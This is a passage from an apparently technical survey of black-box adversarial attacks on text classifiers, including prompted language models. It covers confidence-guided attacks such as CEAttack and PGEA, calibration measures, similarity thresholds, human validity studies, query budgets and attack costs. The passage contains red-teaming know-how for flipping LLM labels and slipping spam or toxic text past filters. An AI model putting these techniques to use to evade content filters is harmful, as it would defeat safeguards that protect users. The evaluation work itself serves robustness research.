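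Such a user would have to run CEAttack with a different prompt and then transfer the altered text to the product. Most products get one label from the model, while CEAttack takes its label from a weighted vote over many guesses. The paper does not report whether its altered texts also mislead the model when it gives a single answer. CEAttack is therefore more useful to a developer testing a classifier built on a closed model than to an outsider.

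### Calibration and ranking

Formento and colleagues support the attack by showing that the elicited confidence is well calibrated. They reason that if the numbers match reality, lowering them should make an error more likely. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

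where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model states 90% confidence in all its answers and 80% are right, the ECE is 0.10.

An attacker needs the model's stated confidence to order texts correctly, which good calibration does not guarantee. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a counterexample. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. An attacker who edited the text would see the same 60% each time.

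A second measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines it as the probability that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than an incorrect one. Random confidence values would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

ECE and AUROC can disagree in either direction. With Llama 3 on StrategyQA, CEAttack's scores had an ECE of only 0.049, the best of the three datasets, but an AUROC of 0.66, the worst. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the opposite when they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. The estimates were far too high, averaging 62% when the model resolved only 10% of the conjectures (an ECE of 0.513), but with an AUROC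 of 0.714 they still carried some information about which ones it could solve.

StrategyQA also has the highest success rate in the table, despite its weak ordering. A more likely reason is that Llama 3 was already unsure of its answers, which made them easy to change. It answered only 60% of the questions correctly before any attack, and guessing would get about half.

The reported AUROC on SST-2 is 0.97, but it probably measures how well the score separates positive reviews from negative ones, instead of correct answers from incorrect ones as in the definition above. This would explain why Formento and colleagues give related precision figures for the "positive" and "negative" classes on SST-2 and StrategyQA, but none for AG News, which has four topics. On a balanced dataset, the labels alone would have an AUROC about equal to the classifier's accuracy, which is 0.91 on SST-2 and 0.60 on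 StrategyQA. By this estimate, the elicited confidence adds about 0.06 on each dataset.

Neither kind of AUROC compares versions of the same text, as an attacker does. In a simulation from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), each question had its own difficulty and ten answers, some right and some wrong. A confidence estimator that used only the difficulty gave all ten answers to a question the same score, yet it achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A classifier's stated confidence could likewise separate easy reviews from hard ones and still stay the same after every synonym substitution.

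Xia and colleagues then tested real models on factual questions, measuring how much the confidence changed when an answer's meaning changed. On a scale where a perfect estimator scores 1, stated confidence scored 0.03 on one dataset and 0.07 on another, while the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.17 and 0.20. These tests changed the answer rather than the question, so they are only indirect evidence about edited texts.

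### Does a synonym move the stated confidence?

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, give more direct evidence. They adapted TextFooler to lower the confidence that Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-3.5 stated when answering multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Averaged over three datasets and four ways of asking, the attack lowered the stated confidence on only 29.3% of questions. It changed 22.2% of the answers that were originally correct. The attack was not designed to cause wrong answers, and the answer often stayed the same when the confidence fell.

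The attack's effect depended heavily on how the prompt asked for the model's confidence. When the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence percentage, the attack lowered the confidence on 3.5% to 25% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. When the prompt asked for a confidence at each step of the reasoning, the figure was 43% to 65%.

One reason for the weak response is that models state only a few different confidence values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, used just eight values across all of SST-2, and more than half the time it stated exactly 95%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on yes/no tasks. The median number of distinct confidence levels was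 six, and the most common level accounted for a median of 58% of cases. For an attacker, having so few values has the same effect as the rounding defense.

Asking for more decimal places does not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, the ranking of cases got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset. CEAttack's long list of guesses partly avoids the problem, since 20 guesses at five levels can produce many different means. When Formento and colleagues replaced the list with one guess and one number between 0 and 1, the attack's success rate with Llama 3 fell from 19.73% to 16.67% on SST-2 and from 45.67% to 25.85% on StrategyQA.

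The model's stated confidence can also change when the text does not. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the same request to a Claude model, its self-ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on one set of exam questions and 0.127 on a harder one. On the harder set, chance variation would usually hide a fall of 0.05. Different prompts may not measure the same thing either. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence from two prompt formats had a correlation of only 0.126.

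*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some evidence about why stated confidence and token probabilities diverge. Altering a model's internal activity at the last token before its answer, where the model has the evidence that produces the answer, had no detectable effect on the confidence it stated afterwards. The same changes just after the answer had large effects. This suggests that the model assesses the finished answer separately instead of reporting the probability with which it chose that answer. If so, swapping a word for a synonym could bring the label close to changing while the stated confidence stayed the same.

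### Stated confidence in 2026 models

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares several sources of confidence for prompted classifiers. The table gives averages for nine open-weight models of roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets. Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect labels.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
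|---|---|---|
| Share of ten repeated answers that agree | 0.254 | 0.569 |
| Percentage stated after the label | 0.212 | 0.658 |
| Level in words stated after the label | 0.150 | 0.636 |
| Token probabilities of the full label | 0.223 | 0.764 |

Confidence stated in words, such as "very confident", was the best calibrated but ranked the answers less well than a stated percentage. Token probabilities ranked the answers far better than a stated percentage but were no better calibrated. An attacker should therefore use stated confidence only when log probabilities are unavailable.

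Larger models seem to state their confidence better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The larger model in each generation scored better than the smaller models from the same generation.

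The worst result, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which nearly always stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Flash-Lite's result matters for classifiers because companies that label text in bulk tend to choose small, cheap models like it. Reasoning may also help. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to round their confidence to multiples of 5%, but that reasoning models did so in only 61.1% of their answers and their confidence tracked correctness more closely.

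None of these 2026 studies edited a text and checked whether the confidence fell before the label changed. They show that the best models' elicited confidence is more informative than Llama 3's was, but not how much an attacker would gain from it. Better calibration may not make an attack more successful. GPT-4o's elicited confidence had an ECE of 0.029 on SST-2, against 0.126 for Llama 3, yet CEAttack succeeded less often against GPT-4o.

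### PGEA and the source of its gains

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, extended CEAttack into the Prompt-Guided Ensemble Attack (PGEA). PGEA keeps the guesses, levels and Dirichlet mean, but adds prefixes to the prompt that urge the model to analyze the text carefully or check its information before answering. It also adds a second source of replacements, a language model that fills in a blank in the text. Each source supplies up to ten candidates per position.

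| Model | Dataset | CEAttack | PGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | 19.73% | 33.93% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 30.74% | 35.95% |
| Llama 3 | StrategyQA | 45.67% | 77.00% |
| Mistral | SST-2 | 17.94% | 30.17% |
| Mistral | AG News | 38.33% | 54.19% |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 39.26% | 75.73% |

Chen and colleagues credit both changes, but they don't test either one alone. Their calibration figures make the prompts an unlikely explanation for the largest gains. On StrategyQA with Mistral, all three prefixes lowered the AUROC, from 0.636 to between 0.536 and 0.612, yet attack success nearly doubled. With Llama 3, the best prefix raised the AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.69.

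Extra candidates are a simpler explanation. When Formento and colleagues let CEAttack try 20 synonyms per word instead of 10, its success on about 100 StrategyQA questions rose from 52% to 60% with no change to the prompt. Words that fill a blank also differ from synonyms because they fit the sentence but may change what the question asks, which may change the correct answer.

The results also vary widely between models. On StrategyQA, PGEA succeeded on only 12.37% of questions against Gemma 2 (9B) and 23.21% against Qwen2.5 (7B). The paper says that PGEA needs fewer queries than earlier attacks but gives no query counts. PGEA could easily need more, since it has two sets of candidates to test and several prompts to choose from.

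### Repeating the question instead

An attacker who cannot prompt the model for a confidence score may still be able to estimate one. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary. If the temperature is above zero, the attacker can send the same text many times and count how often each label comes back. The attacker needs to see only the labels, so this works even with a fixed prompt.

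The difficulty is the number of queries. Suppose the model labels the original text positive with probability p₁ and an altered text positive with probability p₂. For the difference to reach significance at the 95% level, the attacker needs about

n = 1.96² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples of each text. To tell 0.90 from 0.85, n is about 330. Even then the test detects the difference only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes about 680 samples. Comparing ten synonyms for a single word could therefore take thousands of queries. A large effect is much cheaper to find: telling 0.90 from 0.60 takes about 14 samples of each text.

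Formento and colleagues also tried estimating confidence from 20 samples per text at a temperature of 1. On SST-2 with Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.963, nearly the same as the 0.970 from elicited confidence, and the ECE was lower. They rejected the method for attacks because every altered text would need 20 calls. The estimate is also rough with 20 samples, with a standard error of 0.07 when the true probability is 0.90.

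Sampling reveals nothing about the model's confidence if the model gives the same answer every time. In Cook and Song's comparison, sampling ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 gave an AUROC of only 0.569, worse than asking for a percentage once. Merdjanovska and colleagues got 0.573 with four answers from Qwen3-32B.

Randomness can also produce successes that the altered words did not cause. Formento and colleagues mostly kept the temperature near zero but repeated their experiments at 0.7. CEAttack's success rate rose from 19.73% to 35.79% on SST-2 with Llama 3 and from 38.33% to 78.44% on AG News with Mistral. An attack that stops at the first wrong label has another chance to succeed with every query. If each of 43 queries, about the average on AG News, had a 2% chance of a wrong label for reasons unrelated to the edit, the attack would appear to succeed on 58% of texts. Resending the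 final text several times would show whether the wrong label persists.

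## When a changed label counts as a successful attack

If an edit changes what the text says, a changed label is not an error, even if it comes back on every retry. Researchers use different rules for accepting an edited text, and their attacks have different starting points. The edited texts behind a 90% success rate in one experiment may therefore be worse than those behind a 14% rate in another.

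### Attacks that start from opposite ends

Label-only attacks that start from a misclassified text succeed early and use their remaining queries to bring that text closer to the original. TextFooler, which uses scores, starts from the original text and stays fairly close to it, but may never change the label.

Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against BERT on MR, the short film reviews. All five label-only attacks have the same success rate at a given budget because they start with the same procedure. The table shows the best and worst of them at the smallest budget, and LBA and TextFooler at the largest. Similarity is the cosine between sentence vectors.

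| Attack | Queries allowed | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 | 13.69% | 11.39% | 0.885 |
| LBA | 50 | 90.66% | 14.03% | 0.848 |
| Genetic attack | 50 | 90.66% | 30.95% | 0.720 |
| TextFooler | 150 | 73.24% | 14.89% | 0.851 |
| LBA | 150 | 94.61% | 12.05% | 0.874 |

At 50 queries, TextFooler succeeds far less often than the genetic attack, even though it observes more of the classifier's output. It uses about 21 of those queries on the original text and the word ranking, and it rejects synonyms that change the sentence's meaning too much. The starting procedure of the label-only attacks checks only the part of speech. TextFooler's success rate therefore measures how often it finds an acceptable text within 50 queries, while the genetic attack's rate measures how often random synonyms can mislead BERT at all.

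The quality figures are no easier to compare, because they cover only successful attacks. TextFooler's 11.39% is an average over the few reviews whose labels changed quickly, while the label-only averages include many harder reviews. TextFooler had to change more words as its success rate rose with the budget. On AG News, its perturbation rate rose from 6.27% at the smallest budget to 14.38% at the largest. Guo and colleagues exclude an attack from the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20 points below the others.

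A fairer method is to set a limit on how much an attack may change the text and count only the successes within that limit. If a third of LBA's successes at 50 queries changed no more than 10% of the words, its success rate under that limit would be about 30%.

A similarity limit may have an even larger effect. When Guo and colleagues used TextHoaxer on a prompted Llama 2, it succeeded on 89.58% of MR reviews. Formento and colleagues reject any text whose similarity to the original is below a fixed threshold, and in their experiments with Llama 3, TextHoaxer succeeded on 8.43% of the film-review sentences in SST-2. The models and datasets differ, but the limit probably accounts for much of the gap, since TextHoaxer's successes against Llama 2 had an average similarity of only 0.79.

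### Whether the changed text keeps its label

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that an edit must not change the correct output for the text. If an edit makes a positive review negative and the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is right.

Guo and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first had GPT-4o label the texts that had misled BERT at the smallest budget. On MR, GPT-4o gave the original label to between 60.61% and 66.20% of the altered reviews, depending on the attack, compared with 91.5% of the unchanged ones. On the longer Yelp reviews, the figures were 91.97% to 94.67%, compared with 98.4%.

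Ten volunteers also labeled 50 changed reviews for each attack on MR and IMDB, at the middle budget. Their average accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 70.4% on MR and from 64.4% to 90.6% on IMDB. Guessing would give about 50% on either dataset.

To see what these figures do to a success rate, suppose that the checked texts are typical of all the successes, and that a success counts only when the judge gives the original label. Then

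adjusted success rate = reported success rate × share of texts that keep their label.

| Dataset and judge | Attack | Reported | Kept label | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, GPT-4o | Genetic | 90.66% | 60.61% | 54.9% |
| MR, GPT-4o | LBA | 90.66% | 66.20% | 60.0% |
| MR, volunteers | Genetic | 93.57% | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| MR, volunteers | LBA | 93.57% | 70.4% | 65.9% |
| IMDB, volunteers | Genetic | 88.81% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
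| IMDB, volunteers | LBA | 88.81% | 90.6% | 80.5% |

This adjustment treats every answer from the judge as correct. GPT-4o makes mistakes on unchanged reviews too, and with two labels it will sometimes give the original label by luck. Let v be the share of changed texts that still deserve their old label, and g the chance that GPT-4o gives the old label to a text that no longer deserves it. The share c that received the old label is

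c = 0.915v + g(1 − v).

For LBA on MR, c is 0.662. If the bad edits reversed the sentiment, g is about 0.085, v is 0.70, and the adjusted success rate is 63%. If they made the review so unclear that GPT-4o had to guess, g is 0.5, v is 0.39, and the adjusted rate is 35%.

Both estimates assume that GPT-4o is as accurate on valid adversarial examples as on ordinary reviews, but an edit that makes BERT misclassify a review may do the same to GPT-4o. People are better judges of these examples, but the paper doesn't report human accuracy on the original reviews. With 50 texts, the gap of about three points between LBA and the next-best attack on MR could also be due to chance.

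### Human studies of synonym attacks

Morris, Lifland and colleagues had already questioned these attacks in 2020, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They showed people original texts alongside versions changed by TextFooler or by an older genetic attack that uses scores. They then asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

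In one film review from the study, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label for the review changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably judge the new version negative too.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its filters. It raises the minimum similarity between an original word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, sets the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and adds a grammar checker.

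| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word filter accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Success on MR went back up to 52.9% without it, compared with 28.7% without the sentence filter and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

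Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because its filters were looser, not because its search was better. When they gave both searches the same filters, the genetic search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it used over 40 times as many queries.

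Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested whether single substitutions preserve meaning. They took 100 replaced words, with some surrounding text, from each of four attacks. Five crowd workers per item rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The figure was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which also takes its substitutes from BERT.

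Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution is valid. If p is the share of valid substitutions and q(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ q(i) · pⁱ.

With p at 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, but one that changes three words is valid only 1.4% of the time. The paper concludes that, overall, only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's are valid.

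The formula assumes that substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. The estimate could also be too low. For example, if a quarter of the texts had only good substitutions and the rest had only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

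Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey of 378 people. They changed reviews using nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant labelled five changed reviews and five unchanged ones, without seeing the two versions side by side. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the changed reviews and 88.78% of the unchanged ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the changed reviews and 21.43% of the unchanged ones.

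People gave the correct label to between 55.4% and 71.1% of the texts altered by BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, depending on the attack. These three attacks take substitutes from a language model. People correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the rate for the unchanged reviews.

One study found TextFooler's attacks valid about 4% of the time, and another found them about as valid as ordinary text, because the first tested whether the meaning stayed the same and the second tested whether the label did. Replacing "superb" with "fine" changes the meaning of a review but leaves it positive, so the edit fails a strict test of meaning and passes a test of the label. Showing that a classifier made a mistake depends on the label, so Hauser and colleagues' 96% to 99% is not the share of attacks in which the classifier was right.

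The survey was also limited to sentiment in English and texts of at most 50 words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues chose examples evenly across perturbation rates of up to 40%, which doesn't match the distribution of the attacks' results. Its figure for unchanged reviews is still a useful guide to how well people can do. Compared with that figure, the volunteers' 90.6% for LBA on IMDB suggests little damage, while the 62.8% to 70.4% on MR still suggests a real loss.

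### What a similarity threshold measures

Human judges are too slow to use during an attack, so researchers rely on similarity thresholds. CEAttack's threshold is 0.84 for angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors. This allows an angle of at most 28.8 degrees, or a cosine of at least 0.876. The average MR text from every label-only attack in Guo and colleagues' tests on BERT would fail this threshold, even at 150 queries.

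The table puts the thresholds on the cosine scale. Those for the first, second, fourth and fifth attacks come from Hauser and colleagues.

| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | At most 40% of words changed |
| CEAttack | 0.876 | At most five words changed in the main tests |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | Word similarity of at least 0.5 |
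| BAE | 0.936 | None |
| TFAdjusted | 0.98 | Word similarity of at least 0.9, grammar check |

How strict a threshold is also depends on which two texts the program compares. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version with the previous version, not with the original. Each step could turn the sentence vector by up to 28.6 degrees, so two steps could lower the cosine to 0.54. When they compared each version with the original, the attack's success rate on AG News fell from 84.99% to 24.95%. With no sentence check, the rate was 88.79%, so the uncorrected check had blocked few attacks.

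Even a correctly computed sentence similarity can miss a change that matters for the label. BAE has a much stricter sentence-similarity threshold than BERT-Attack, yet people rated its substitutions lower. A sentence encoder compresses the topic, wording and attitude of a text into one vector. Changing a single word leaves most of the sentence the same, so the vector may barely change even if that word determined the label.

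Adding a negation can change a text's correct label. In one restaurant review that Guo and colleagues print, TextHoaxer changed "would be the enchiladas" to "couldnt be the enchiladas", which turns a recommendation into its opposite. The rest of the review still praises the food, so its correct label probably stays the same, but the same edit could reverse the label of a one-sentence review. Substitutions can also weaken sentiment gradually. "Superb", "good" and "adequate" occur in similar contexts, and a series of small steps between such words can turn praise into indifference.

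A changed text can also pass the threshold and keep its correct label while reading very oddly. In an example from Formento and colleagues, the phrase "seems to be under the illusion", from a critic's complaint about a director, became "appear to get under the trickery". The changed review scored 0.84, and Llama 3 wrongly labelled it positive, although it is still plainly a complaint.

Stricter similarity thresholds help on average, since Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution when its word or sentence similarity was higher. But they also found acceptable substitutions below TFAdjusted's limits of 0.9 and 0.98, so its success rates of 5% to 14% probably understate how often a valid attack exists. Some of the attacks that meet these limits are hard to dispute. In a review that begins "Skip the film", changing only "film" to "films" turned BERT's label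 from negative to positive.

### Whether readers may notice the change

These criticisms assume that a good attack preserves the meaning and looks natural. But Yangyi Chen and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) that real attackers need a text to keep serving its purpose, even if its exact meaning changes. A spammer who wants people to visit a shop can reword the offer completely or misspell half of it, as long as readers still understand where to go. A high similarity threshold would reject both messages, even though both would serve the spammer's purpose.

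In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which covers adversarial examples in general, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no real-world case in which an attacker had to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original. An attacker who can choose any starting text might not need to edit it at all. If a filter misses 3% of spam, someone who sends 100 different messages can expect about three to get through.

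*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym attacks implausible for spammers and social-media users, partly because they require inside knowledge of the model or unlimited access to its predictions. The paper proposes simpler edits, such as deleting letters or joining words, that leave the text decipherable to people. The objection about access is somewhat weaker now that label-only attacks can work with 50 queries, but few spammers need a text that reads like the original.

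How natural an adversarial text must be depends on whether it has to deceive its reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing messages fail if they look machine-made, because they have to deceive a person as well as a filter. In an example from Morris and colleagues, someone who downloads a pirated document knows that the uploader has altered it and doesn't care. Insults are closer to the pirated document, since an insult with an odd word in it usually still hurts its target.

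Chen and colleagues' argument weakens the case for similarity thresholds, but some check is still necessary, because rewriting a toxic comment until it is no longer toxic does not count as evading a filter. For tasks like this, people would have to judge whether the message still does harm, because sentence similarity measures this poorly. Chen and colleagues' Advbench collection covers disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. Na and colleagues used it to test Q-FAKER, but still measured quality by sentence similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors, averaged over successful attacks only.

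This argument applies poorly to film reviews, because nobody gains by making a filter mistake praise for criticism. Attacks on such benchmarks serve to test the classifier, which requires a reliable correct answer. The edit must therefore preserve the review's correct label, but it matters much less whether a reader would notice the change.

### What a comparable report should state

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev and separates real errors from cases where the edit changed the right answer. It attacks only questions that the model first answers correctly, and other language models then review whether each edit preserved the right answer. This review kept 5,586 of 7,802 edited inputs, including 69% of those with synonym substitutions. Edits that fool a model go through a second, stricter review, because wrongly keeping one would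 inflate the success rate.

Resending every question unchanged changed 0.17% of Jev's correct decisions. This is the noise floor to compare with the 46.3% success rate across all the attacks.

If reviewers check the attack's results, researchers must also decide how to count rejected texts. Suppose an attack changes the label of 40 texts out of 100, and reviewers reject ten of the 40. The success rate is 30% if the ten count as failures, or 33% (30 out of 90) if the researchers remove them from the test set.

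For two success rates to be comparable, each report would need to give:

- **The attacker's position:** what each query returns, how many queries the attacker may use, and whether the search starts from the original or from a misclassified text.
- **The filters:** the source of the substitutes, the sentence encoder, whether the similarity is cosine or angular, the threshold, and confirmation that the program compares every version with the original.
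- **Success at several limits:** the share of all attacked texts with a wrong label at, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of words changed, so that easy successes do not flatter the average quality.
- **Human labels for changed and unchanged texts:** the number of texts and judges, the exact question, and whether rejected texts count as failures.
- **The noise floor:** how often the label changes when the researcher resends the same text.
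- **What has to survive the edit:** the label, the full meaning, a natural style or only the attacker's purpose, with a reason for the choice.

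## How queries are counted, limited and avoided

In this report, a query is one submission of one text to the victim model, for which the attacker receives an output. Sending the same text twice counts as two queries, and requests to other models don't count. Papers often use a different definition or don't define the term, so two papers that both allow "100 queries" may allow different numbers of calls to the victim.

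### What goes into the count

Label-only attacks that start from a misclassified text first have to find one. Guo and colleagues count the queries for this step, so an attack with a budget of 50 has fewer than 50 left for improving the text. If a paper counted only the queries used for improvement, the same budget would allow more queries in total. Yu and colleagues also count the first step, but their printed algorithm checks the total only after a full round of search. With the paper's settings, a round takes about 48 queries, so an attack could exceed its limit by nearly that many. That is a small overrun on their budget of 2,000, but it would nearly double a budget of 50.

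Including failed attempts can change an average even more, as in the comparison of CEAttack with SSPAttack. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 texts after an average of 30 queries and fails on each of the other 60 after 100 queries, it averages 30 queries over its successes and 72 over all attempts.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) averages query counts over successful attacks only. One image attack it tested succeeded on 33% of images with an average of two queries. Each attempt ended as soon as a detector flagged it, so the average includes only attacks that succeeded quickly enough to avoid being flagged.

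A search may also produce the same text twice. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same text, an attacker who has stored the first answer can reuse it without losing information. If the answers vary, submitting the text again can provide new information and should count as another query.

A query also doesn't always match one request. OpenAI's Decisions API accepts up to 400 questions in a single request, while CEAttack sends two requests for each altered text. Query counts can also miss refusals. *PivotAttack* excludes texts that a language model refused to label, although an attacker would have spent queries on them.

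The largest omission from query counts is the attacker's calls to its own helper models. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested automated fact-checkers that return only "true" or "false". The attack uses GPT-4o to rewrite a claim and may query the victim up to ten times. Each round can also involve four calls to helper models, which write the text, check it and revise the instructions. A failed attack therefore makes ten queries and about 40 helper calls.

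The helper and the victim can even be the same model. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to attack a classifier built on GPT-4o, and Llama 3 (70B) to attack one built on Llama 3. Calls to the helper don't count as queries to the classifier because they use different prompts, but this setup assumes the attacker knows which model the victim runs on.

With GPT-4o as the helper instead, the success rate against Llama 3 fell on all five datasets, from a range of 61–100% to 48–93%. Part of the fall may come from stricter filtering, because the helper also judged whether each text kept its meaning, and Sultana and colleagues consider GPT-4o the better judge.

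### Budgets from thousands of queries to ten

Maheshwary and colleagues set no fixed query limit in the main tests of their early label-only attack. Later papers set limits that differ by a factor of 200. Attacks on longer texts need more queries, so the last column shows each limit divided by the length of a typical text.

| Paper | Queries allowed per text | Typical text | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
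| Yu and colleagues (2022) | 2,000 | IMDB review, 215 words | 9.3 |
| Guo and colleagues (2026), largest budget | 1,000 | IMDB review, 215 words | 4.7 |
| Guo and colleagues (2026), smallest budget | 50 | MR review, 20 words | 2.5 |
| *PivotAttack* (2026) | 100 | MR review, 20 words | 5.0 |
| *PivotAttack* (2026) | 100 | Yelp review, 152 words | 0.7 |
| Bethany and colleagues (2026) | 10 | Political claim, about 17 words | 0.6 |

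Guo and colleagues based their limits on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs on each dataset, which gives long reviews more queries. *PivotAttack* allows 100 queries for every text. That is too few to test deleting each word of an average Yelp review once, which helps explain why every attack in that paper succeeds on fewer than 10% of Yelp reviews against BERT.

The query budget can determine which attack looks best. This table shows the share of words that each label-only attack changed on MR in tests by Guo and colleagues.

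| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 30.95% | 27.17% | 24.14% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 16.91% | 15.76% |
| LeapAttack | 23.63% | 16.96% | 14.66% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 16.23% | 14.42% |
| LBA | 14.03% | 12.41% | 12.05% |

At 50 queries, TextHoaxer ranks second and HQA-Attack fourth, but at 150 their ranks are swapped. HQA-Attack tests many restorations and synonyms for each word, which helps only if it has enough queries. The same reversal occurs on AG News but not on the two datasets of longer texts, where TextHoaxer stays ahead even at the largest query budget.

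The ranking of attacks with score access also depends on the number of queries allowed. On MR, TextBugger, which mixes character and word edits, had a success rate 19 percentage points above TextFooler's with 50 queries but 10 points below it with 150.

When queries are few, attacks that use scores can do worse than attacks that see only labels. Yu and colleagues compared three label-only attacks on IMDB with two that use scores, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization. At 2,000 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded on 77.0% to 81.5% of reviews and the other two on 50.9% and 60.3%. With more queries, the attacks that use scores improved quickly but stayed below TextHacker, one of the label-only attacks. TextFooler, which also uses scores but modifies a single text instead of a population, succeeded on 75.00% of IMDB reviews with 1,000 queries in tests by Guo and colleagues.

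*PivotAttack* compares eight attacks at six budgets from 50 to 500 queries. On MR, with a fine-tuned version of the small language model Qwen2.5 as the victim, it reports that PivotAttack leads at every budget and that its lead grows as the budget increases. The paper's explanation is that more queries give better estimates of which words keep the label from changing. At 100 queries, PivotAttack leads LimeAttack, the next best, by 2.1 percentage points.

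Other results in the paper fit this account less well. In the tests that remove one component at a time, the full attack did worse with 300 queries than with 100, by 0.8 percentage points on MR and 1.6 on Yelp. The paper doesn't name the victim model for the 300-query tests. A different victim could explain the drop, but if the victim was the same, the extra queries didn't improve the attack.

### Price and speed

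Money seldom stops an attack on a single text. In their cost analysis, Bethany and colleagues put the price of GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a prompt containing a short review takes 100 tokens and the answer takes one. A query then costs

100 × $0.000005 + 1 × $0.000015 = $0.000515,

and 100 queries cost about five cents. If a long review brings the prompt to 350 tokens, 2,000 queries cost about $3.53.

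Researchers face larger bills because they attack many texts with many methods. *PivotAttack* runs eight attacks against one of its victim models on five datasets of 1,000 texts each, which could take four million queries at 100 per text. The paper uses models that the researchers can run themselves. Yu and colleagues tested a commercial service, Amazon's sentiment classifier, but on only 20 reviews because of the cost.

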